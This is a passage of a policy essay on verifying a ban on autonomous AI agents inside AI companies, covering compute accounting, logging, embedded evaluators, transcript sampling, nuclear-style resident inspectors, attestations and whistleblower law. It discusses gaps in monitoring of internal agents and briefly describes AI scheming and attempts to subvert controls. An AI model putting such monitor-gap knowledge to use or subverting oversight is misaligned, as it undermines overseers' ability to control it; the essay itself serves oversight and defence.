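The account would still be valuable under a tool-only rule. It would limit the scale of cheating, because a company that wanted to move most of its research to secret agents would soon need more chips than the account's margin of error would cover. The inspector could also use it to decide where to concentrate. If 94% of the compute is well accounted for, she can spend most of her time on the remaining 6% and on the internal jobs whose purpose is unclear.

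### Internal inference is not the same as agentic use

Even if this account were perfectly accurate, it would not show whether a company was running agents. Dean and Larsen define internal inference as inference for the company's own use, which includes evaluations, internal coding agents and the practice attempts a model learns from in some kinds of training. It would also include an engineer's code completions. The category therefore contains plenty of work that a tool-only rule would allow. It also misses any agent that an employee runs through the company's public product, since the database may record that as customer use.

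The 45 chip-hours of m6-preview in the sample log could have come from engineers using code completion or from an autonomous agent. The row's 6.2 million tokens are enough for 3,100 completions, perhaps a day's work for a team of engineers, if each completion takes 2,000 tokens, including the code the model reads first. They are also enough for one agent to work for about six hours at a million tokens an hour. The row would have the same key, model, chips and number of tokens in either case. An outsider would learn even less from the published summary, because it has no separate line for internal inference.

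Transcripts could show whether a model was running as an agent. Because an agent's program keeps adding results to the text it sends, an overnight run would reach the server as hundreds of requests, many of them slightly longer than the one before and containing the output of commands. The exception for zero data retention would remove this evidence. That exception makes sense for customers with confidential records, but under a tool-only rule companies would have to keep the text of all internal requests.

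The database would also need several new fields. One would link all the requests that belong to the same task, so that an auditor could see an eight-hour run as a single piece of work instead of several hundred small ones. Another would record who last gave an instruction and when. A count of the actions since then and a list of the program's permissions would give the auditor most of what they need to apply the test for agents to each task. The database should also identify the program that sent the requests, because a code editor and an agent might use the same key. With these fields, the company could report how many chip-hours it spent on unattended work, which should be zero under a tool-only rule.

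Some of these fields would be easier to falsify than others. The server can record when a request arrived and what text it contained, but the company writes the program that calls the model, and that program would supply the names of people and the list of permissions. An auditor could check those names and permissions against other records. For example, if the database shows that an engineer approved 400 actions between six in the evening and two in the morning, the company's door records or her calendar might show that she had gone home.

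## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An inspector can use a record of chip-hours to decide which internal jobs deserve attention, but someone still has to read the transcripts and question the staff to find out whether those jobs were agents. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders do some of this work as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The current evaluators are studying safety, not enforcing a ban on agents, and the companies set most of the terms. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would need much of the same access and would probably face the same restrictions.

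### How access grew in 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Testing a finished model would be even less useful under a tool-only rule, because a company can use the same model as a tool at one time and as an agent at another.

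Apollo cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which looked at agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for the point about procedures. According to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), METR's report was an early use of AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work.

The companies promised much more in September, after the details of the Hugging Face break-in became known. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Six days later, the Forum published its conditions in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories asked for evaluators who are independent of the company, control their own reports and have the access of a highly privileged employee. They also asked for several evaluating organisations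 at each company and protection from retaliation.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, comes closest to what a tool-only rule would need. It recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

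On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord creates no legally binding rules, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord would be considerably stronger if the board had the power to choose the auditors.

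On 14 October, METR published its own proposal for access, which suggests enough capacity to read 400 million tokens of transcripts a minute. METR intends AI models to do this reading, since a fast human reads only about 400 tokens a minute. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

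### What the companies allow

The terms differ a good deal, even between two groups working at OpenAI in the same month.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators see | Internal information, with employee-like access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
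| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| What they can publish | Their conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions | A report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Duration | An assessment of October 2026, published 5 November | Four months | Six weeks |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction works in practice. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could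 not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing. They still have to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

At OpenAI, the evaluators have less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

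Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the most serious restriction for a tool-only rule. If Transluce found a thousand agents running on such a model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. A law would have to give the inspector the right to report such findings to a regulator.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal deployment among the areas they will examine. But Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors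 can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to a rule quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team leaves agents running all night. Apollo would have to find the runs in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm them. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, from which an alert reader could infer something, but not what the engineer had said.

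By 4 December, Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had limited its work too much for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's freedom to criticise OpenAI while its staff are still working inside the company is a point in favour of the arrangement. But OpenAI hosts the evaluators voluntarily and can decline to have them back after the four months end. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are still to be agreed.

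### Turning "no agents" into a claim that someone can test

Evaluators need a clear goal as well as good access. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they start from specific safety claims by the developer, try to verify or falsify them, and report publicly on the results. In a financial audit, the company likewise states its accounts and the auditor tests them.

Apollo focuses on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that someone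 would have noticed if the model had reasoned about it.

The last claim supports the third. A company's assurance that something never happened is weak evidence if the company would not have noticed it, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

The claim "no autonomous agents are in use here" needs similar treatment, starting with its wording. "Here" has to include rented chips, contractors and accounts with other AI companies. "In use" needs dates and a rule on whether testing counts. "Autonomous agent" needs a threshold, such as a maximum number of actions between human inputs. With 20 actions as an example threshold, a usable version might be: "Between 1 January and 31 March, no AI system working for the company, on any computer, took more than 20 actions in a row without a decision by a person, except in the tests listed in an appendix." Following Apollo's pattern, this claim divides into four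 parts.

| Claim | Evidence the evaluator would need | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no system set up to run agents | Source code of every program that calls a model; permissions of every account; list of scheduled jobs | A program that feeds a model's output back to it and carries out its requests |
| An employee who tried to run an agent would fail | Tests from ordinary staff accounts, at times the company does not know in advance | A test agent that runs past the limit |
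| Nobody ran an agent during the period | Random sample of logged sessions; interviews with staff of the evaluator's choosing; bills from contractors and AI services | One session over the limit |
| If someone had run an agent, the records would show it | Comparison of logs with chip-hours; agent sessions planted to see whether the company finds them | Unexplained computing, or a planted session that nobody finds |

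The second claim would be hard for any company to make honestly. Engineers need permission to write and run programs, and one of them could write a crude agent loop in an afternoon. A company could block its main servers from answering hundreds of chained requests without a human login, but much stricter limits would make the model useless as a tool. The company might do better to drop this claim and rely on the other three.

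Evaluators can quantify the fourth claim by planting agent sessions for the company's own search to find. If they plant 30 varied sessions and the search finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least about 90% of sessions like those. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would need to plant about 300, and the search would have to find them all. The law would have to exempt the planted agents from the ban. The evaluators would also have to invent the kinds of session that a cheat would run, which is difficult.

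### How many sessions to read

The third claim calls for a random sample, and the arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose a fraction *f* of the sessions in the log break the rule and the evaluator draws *n* of them at random. As with repeated daily checks during a waiting period, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a fraction *f* of sessions break the rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* sessions includes none of them is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For an evaluator to be 95% confident of catching at least one, that chance must fall to 0.05. When *f* is small, this takes about 3/*f* sessions, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If one session in 10,000 breaks the rule, she needs to sample about 30,000.

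The table shows how long this would take at 400 million tokens a minute, the rate METR suggests, if each session used a million tokens. That is a generous allowance, since a code completion might take only 2,000.

| Sessions that break the rule | Sample for 95% confidence | Tokens to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300 million | 45 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 billion | 75 minutes |
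| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 trillion | 5 days |

Even if all 30,000 sessions were eight-hour runs of eight million tokens each, the reading would take ten hours.

People would need longer to check the sessions that the model flags. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, the first pass flagged about 2%. At that rate, the sample would produce 600 doubtful sessions, which would take one person five weeks to review at 20 minutes each. If the model misses half of the violations it reads, the evaluator needs a sample twice as large.

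The evaluator can reduce the work by drawing tokens at random instead of sessions and reading the session each token belongs to. Longer sessions are then more likely to be picked. Suppose there is one overnight run of eight million tokens for every 9,999 completions of 2,000 tokens. The run is one session in 10,000 but accounts for 29% of the tokens, so nine draws give a 95% chance of finding such a run. A company could respond by splitting its runs into short sessions, which the evaluator would have to rejoin before sampling.

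This assumes that the evaluator draws the sample herself, after the company has handed over the log or locked its contents. If the company picks the sessions, or learns which ones she will pick early enough to alter them, it can make the result meaningless.

### Sessions missing from the log

The formula applies only to the sessions in the log. Suppose a company runs ten million sessions in a quarter and logs 99% of them. The evaluator reads 30,000 logged sessions at random and finds no violations. She can be 95% confident that at most about one logged session in 10,000, or 990 in total, breaks the rule. But the log is missing 100,000 sessions, and every one of them could be an agent. She can therefore conclude, with the same confidence, only that there were no more than about 100,990 violations.

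If she reads ten times as many, the figure for the log falls from 990 to 99, but the total falls by less than 1%, from 100,990 to 100,099. If she instead got the company to log half of the missing sessions, she would nearly halve the total without reading much more.

In practice, the missing sessions are probably more likely than the logged ones to involve forbidden agents, since anyone running such an agent would avoid the log. If nobody runs agents on the logged systems, *f* is zero there, and no sample will find one, however large. METR therefore reads fast enough for this purpose, and spending money on finding unlogged work would help a tool-only rule more than spending it on faster reading.

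Records can be missing even when a developer is not cheating. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI has since extended it to all such runs of its most capable models. Nobody had hidden the runs, but a sample of only the monitored sessions would have missed this whole category of agent activity. Finding the gap took people with deep access who asked what the system covered.

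An evaluator can estimate how much is missing from the log by comparing it with the company's account of its compute use. That account's margin of error might be about 6%, and reading every transcript perfectly would not reduce it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors to private nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and normally has at least two at each operating site. They have offices there, watch the operators at work, attend meetings and follow up problems that the plant's own staff have recorded.

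Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have a much stronger legal position at nuclear plants than any AI evaluator has at an AI company. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the plant must give them immediate, unfettered access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to the usual security and safety checks, and must provide free office space. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The plant's owner cannot end the arrangement and keep running the reactor. The NRC chooses the inspectors and moves them to other sites after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

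A tool-only rule could include nearly all of this. An inspector employed by a government agency could have a desk at OpenAI, a staff login, the right to walk into any meeting and the right to talk to anyone without telling the company. Altman has promised "employee-like access", which is close to the wording of the nuclear regulation, but OpenAI has so far offered something closer to a supervised visit.

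A law could not give inspectors at AI companies the physical evidence that a nuclear reactor provides. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can see whether a valve is open, hear whether a pump is running, and compare the gauge on a pipe with the reading in the control room. If the plant's paperwork is wrong, she has a chance of catching the error herself. A reactor at full power also gives off an enormous amount of heat and sends electricity to a grid that somebody else operates, so nobody could run a second one in the next room without her noticing.

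An outside inspector in a data centre could count the server cabinets, read their labels and check that they were drawing power. But a cabinet running an agent looks and sounds the same as one answering requests for code completions, and gives off similar heat. She might learn a little more in the office, where she could notice that a team arrives each morning to finished work that nobody stayed late to do. For almost everything else, she would depend on information displayed by software that the company wrote.

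Resident inspectors can miss even physical damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were posted at the site. They could have examined the lid, but they could not check everything, and the plant's owner had not drawn attention to the leak. An inspector at an AI company with the same legal powers would be in a weaker position, because an AI agent leaves no visible physical traces such as rust stains.

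### Secrets, security and independence

Companies most often object that outsiders would learn their trade secrets. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a sentence or two, such as the design of a new algorithm. Evaluators can analyse bulk information on the company's own machines, with a limit on how much can leave them. Evaluators can't forget a short secret on request, so Apollo relies on non-disclosure agreements to protect it. Apollo points out that financial auditors routinely see sensitive information before investors do, and that chip factories handle the designs of competing customers.

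Thirty thousand agent transcripts are bulk data, but a single transcript may describe the idea behind the company's next model. An inspector who reads the logs would inevitably learn things worth a great deal to a rival.

An evaluator checking for autonomous agents would, however, need to publish very little. METR's report on Anthropic left out much of its evidence because the subject was how Anthropic does research. An evaluator could report finding two violations in 30,000 randomly selected sessions without revealing any research methods. The exception is the evidence that the log covers nearly all the company's work, which requires figures on computing. Anthropic names these as an example of commercially sensitive information. The evaluator could publish the percentage covered and give the underlying figures only to the regulator.

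Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. An inspector working on the company's machines would likewise need to hide her search terms and her choice of sessions, because the company could use them to learn how to write logs that pass inspection. The sensible compromise is a machine on the company's premises that the company cannot look into and from which the inspector cannot copy files freely, though both sides would have to trust whoever set it up.

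The security of model weights is a separate worry, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for letting evaluators examine the inside of models and discuss the safeguards this would require. Each additional account also gives hackers another way in. But an inspector looking for agents hardly needs the weights. She needs logs, source code, permissions and bills, and an employee can run a model in front of her if she wants to see it work. The risk is therefore fairly small for this kind of inspection, though it is real for other kinds of assessment.

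Doubts about evaluators' independence are harder to answer. The company chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew them, so a group whose reputation depends on access has a reason to protect that access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wide doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Financial ties add to the concern. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. The Forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, which seems hard to reconcile with a partnership on that scale. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks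 a lot like contracting, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Some evaluators take precautions against conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no compensation from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods. These measures address personal interests but not the company's power to choose its evaluators. The nuclear industry handles this better. Operators pay the government fees that cover most of the NRC's costs, but the government hires the inspectors, so an operator cannot save money by having a friendlier inspector.

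Employees may object too, because an inspector who samples sessions will read what named people typed, and if she checks approvals against door records she will know when they went home. Some of this is unavoidable, but the company can already read the same logs, and the inspector has no interest in who is slow or rude. She could work with code numbers instead of names and ask for a name only when a session looked like a violation. Private messages are more sensitive. Von Arx is right that people mention what they are really doing on Slack, but they also discuss their health and their managers there. Searching for particular projects or programs, and recording each search, would be easier to defend than browsing freely.

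OpenAI's current rules protect staff more from the evaluators than from OpenAI itself. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, OpenAI will hear of it before the conversation goes far. That may be a minor nuisance for most subjects, but it would probably deter someone who wanted to report a hidden agent.

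## Employee attestations and whistleblowers

An engineer who knows about a hidden agent could quickly tell a regulator what an evaluator might not find in a year of reading logs. The regulator can ask employees for this information through signed statements or interviews, or it can protect and reward those who volunteer it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is employee attestation, in which at least five employees from different divisions of a company would periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

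A company that wants to cheat can get its five signatures from people willing to lie, but each of them risks punishment and might later confess. It is easier to pick five people who know nothing about the agents, and then no one has to lie.

### A statement for employees to sign

Under a tool-only rule, each signer could make a personal version of the claim that embedded evaluators would test:

> Between 1 January and 31 March, I did not run, order or approve any AI system that took more than 20 actions in a row without a decision by a person. I do not know or suspect that anyone else did so for the company, whether on its own computers, on rented ones, at a contractor or through an account with another AI company. I know of no plan to do so. The only exceptions are the tests listed in the appendix. Before signing, I made these checks: ____. I could not check the following: ____.

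If the statement said "autonomous agent" instead, the company's lawyers might tell staff that a system is autonomous only if nobody approves any of its actions. An engineer who had clicked "approve" all evening could then honestly sign that she had run no autonomous agents. She might still sign the version above, reasoning that each click was a decision, so the regulator should publish examples of what counts as a decision. Scher suggests teaching researchers what the rules forbid, which would cost little and make attestations more useful. The regulator should do the teaching, since the company might prefer a narrow definition.

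The two blanks at the end may be the most useful part. If a signer writes "none" in the first, the regulator can tell that her attestation is weak evidence.

The regulator should choose which employees sign, choose different ones every quarter, and receive the attestations directly. If the company collected them, it could replace a reluctant signer with a willing one without anyone outside knowing. An employee who declined to sign wouldn't have to explain why, but the regulator would know whom to interview first.

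### What five honest people can miss

Few employees see enough of a company to vouch for all of it.

| Signer | Knows first-hand | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | How her own team uses models | What other teams do |
| Manager of the computing clusters | Which jobs ran on which chips | Whether a job was code completion or an agent |
| Security engineer | Accounts, permissions and network traffic | What people did with the access they were allowed |
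| Developer of internal tools | The programs the company supports for calling models | Scripts that staff wrote for themselves |
| Accountant | Bills for rented chips, contractors and AI services | What the suppliers ran |

Suppose two researchers run fifty agents every night and book the chips as "model evaluation". The cluster manager sees an ordinary booking, the security engineer sees two people using authorized permissions, and the accountant sees no new bills. The research engineer works on another team, and the tools developer has never seen the script that runs the agents. All five can honestly sign the attestation, although the company is breaking the rule. Executives would be no more likely to know, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

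Attestations would work better against agents that a company uses openly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Many employees must have known about work on that scale. Under a tool-only rule, Anthropic would have struggled to find five people in different divisions who could honestly sign. It would have had to stop, persuade staff to lie, or move the work to a much smaller group.

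### The Sarbanes-Oxley precedent

Scher models executive attestations on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They must also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, report how well these work, and confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

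Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires another certificate. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the violation is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

The evidence on whether this reduced false reporting is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after 2002 companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better, and more on business decisions such as cutting research budgets or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act also tightened auditing, and the scandals had frightened managers, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007)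 came closer to isolating it by studying a separate 2002 order that made the heads of large companies certify their accounts. It found that investors hardly reacted to the certificates.

A tool-only rule would probably lead to something like the shift from accounting tricks to business decisions. Managers who feared prison for a false statement might stop running agents overnight and instead have engineers approve the same steps as fast as they could click.

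Executives can also plead ignorance. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although a judge in a civil case later held him liable. The chief executive of an AI company could claim ignorance more plausibly, because two people can run fifty agents, whereas a fraud the size of HealthSouth's needs many people to falsify the books.

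For a tool-only rule, the most useful part of Sarbanes-Oxley is its requirements on controls. Bank chief executives already attest to their controls under the Volcker Rule. An AI company's chief executive could certify that the company had searched for agents, how it had searched, and how many of the regulator's planted sessions it had found. She could verify all of that before signing, and it would be much easier to prove that her answer was false than that she knew about a hidden project.

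California already penalises large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its legislature weakened the provision before passing SB 53. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption is fair to an executive who checked for autonomous agents and found none, but a tool-only rule would have to make clear that signing an attestation without checking isn't reasonable.

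### Whom the law protects

Scher expects whistleblowers, along with traditional intelligence gathering, to be the most effective way of detecting secret projects. Whether the law protects whistleblowers depends on where they work, whether they are employees or contractors, and what they report.

| | California | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | No | Since 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
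| Who is protected | Employees | Current and former employees; a version in the defence bill adds contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | Violations of law; for some safety staff, catastrophic risks too | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Violations of the AI Act |
| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Reinstatement and back pay, with damages in some countries |

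California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. If a legislature passed a tool-only rule, an engineer in California who reported a hidden agent would have this protection from the day the rule took effect, without having to show that the agent was dangerous.

SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when no one has broken a law, but only if they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Running an autonomous agent overnight to fix bugs would rarely create such a risk.

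A company's voluntary promise to run no agents would give whistleblowers less protection than a law would. The company could strengthen the promise by putting it in its published safety framework, which would make breaking it a reportable violation under SB 53. That law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and LawAI concludes that any employee who reports a failure to do so has legal protection.

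Contractors have no such protection, because California's legislature removed them from the bill. This is a serious gap when a contractor may be running the agents, as Irregular was in 2026. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation. Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, because employees can claim damages and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, recover their legal fees. The National Law Review notes that SB 53 also bars companies from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent protected reports.

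Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act. But the state's general whistleblower law protects both employees and contractors who report danger or illegality. Illinois has passed an AI safety law that includes whistleblower protections and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the act in May 2025, and it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress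 almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

EU law protects the widest range of people and requires employers to prove that a dismissal was unrelated to a report. Staff can use an online tool to report to the EU's AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act within about three months. The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate since August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so it can act on these reports.

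The EU's whistleblower protections have two weaknesses for a tool-only rule. Koivula and Koch say in their guide to the rules that it is unclear whether the protections cover risks that arise solely from internal deployment. They also explain that the protections apply only if EU law governs the person's working relationship with the company. An engineer in Dublin would qualify, but most of her colleagues in San Francisco would not.

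### Would employees speak?

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter published on 28 July 2026 that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

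The letter shows that many of the people closest to this work are worried about where it is heading, but it is weak evidence that they would report their employers. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so an employee who signed was agreeing with her bosses, and she revealed no secrets by doing so. The think tank IFP points out that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that its request was general enough to cover many policies.

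In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it is responsible for how it uses models internally as well as for what it releases, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources discussed unreleased models, apparently without permission, which is much closer to what a whistleblower would have to do. But they spoke anonymously and mostly in general terms. A regulator would need to know which project was running agents, on which machines and since when, and giving those details would make an employee easier to identify.

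Others have spoken openly after deciding to leave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic employee named Coxon had left over safety concerns. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported several public warnings and resignations in February. People who have resigned can still describe what they saw, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

Employees also have strong reasons to stay silent. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but he couldn't have counted on that. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Her former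 colleagues can't know who is right, and that uncertainty may discourage them from speaking up.

Loyalty may matter as much as money in an employee's decision to report. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. An engineer who shares that fear might think that reporting her employer to the regulator would help a worse company. A tool-only rule would make reporting harder for her if she suspected that rivals were cheating too, and she would have no way to find out whether they were.

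### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects as a result of their reports. According to Scher, it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He would copy both its rewards and its anonymity protections.

There is evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large frauds at American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The industries also differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

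If a whistleblower's reward is a percentage of the fine, a small fine produces a small reward. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a 10 to 30% share would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the $2 million Kokotajlo stood to lose. To match that amount, the regulator would have to collect at least $6.7 million at the 30% rate, or $20 million at 10%. A tool-only rule with small fines would therefore need a fixed minimum reward.

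Rewards also attract false and trivial reports. Under a tool-only rule, employees might report every colleague who approved a model's suggestions too quickly. The regulator could discourage such reports by paying only for those that led to a penalty, as the SEC does, and by ignoring violations the company had already found and disclosed.

### Interviews and how many people know

An inspector can also question people who would never come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, though representatives of the inspected country attend. An engineer is unlikely to admit anything in front of her manager, so a tool-only rule should allow private interviews. These would also protect whistleblowers, because if an inspector talks to a hundred people in a week, the company can't easily tell which of them revealed the agents.

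An inspector's questions should be about particular pieces of work. Employees can answer "Do you use autonomous agents?" by repeating the company's guidance. They will find it harder to give a rehearsed answer if the inspector opens a change to the training code, made at three in the morning, and asks who decided on it, what else they tried and why they rejected it. Someone who did the work can usually answer these questions. Polygraphs would add little because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening, although Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

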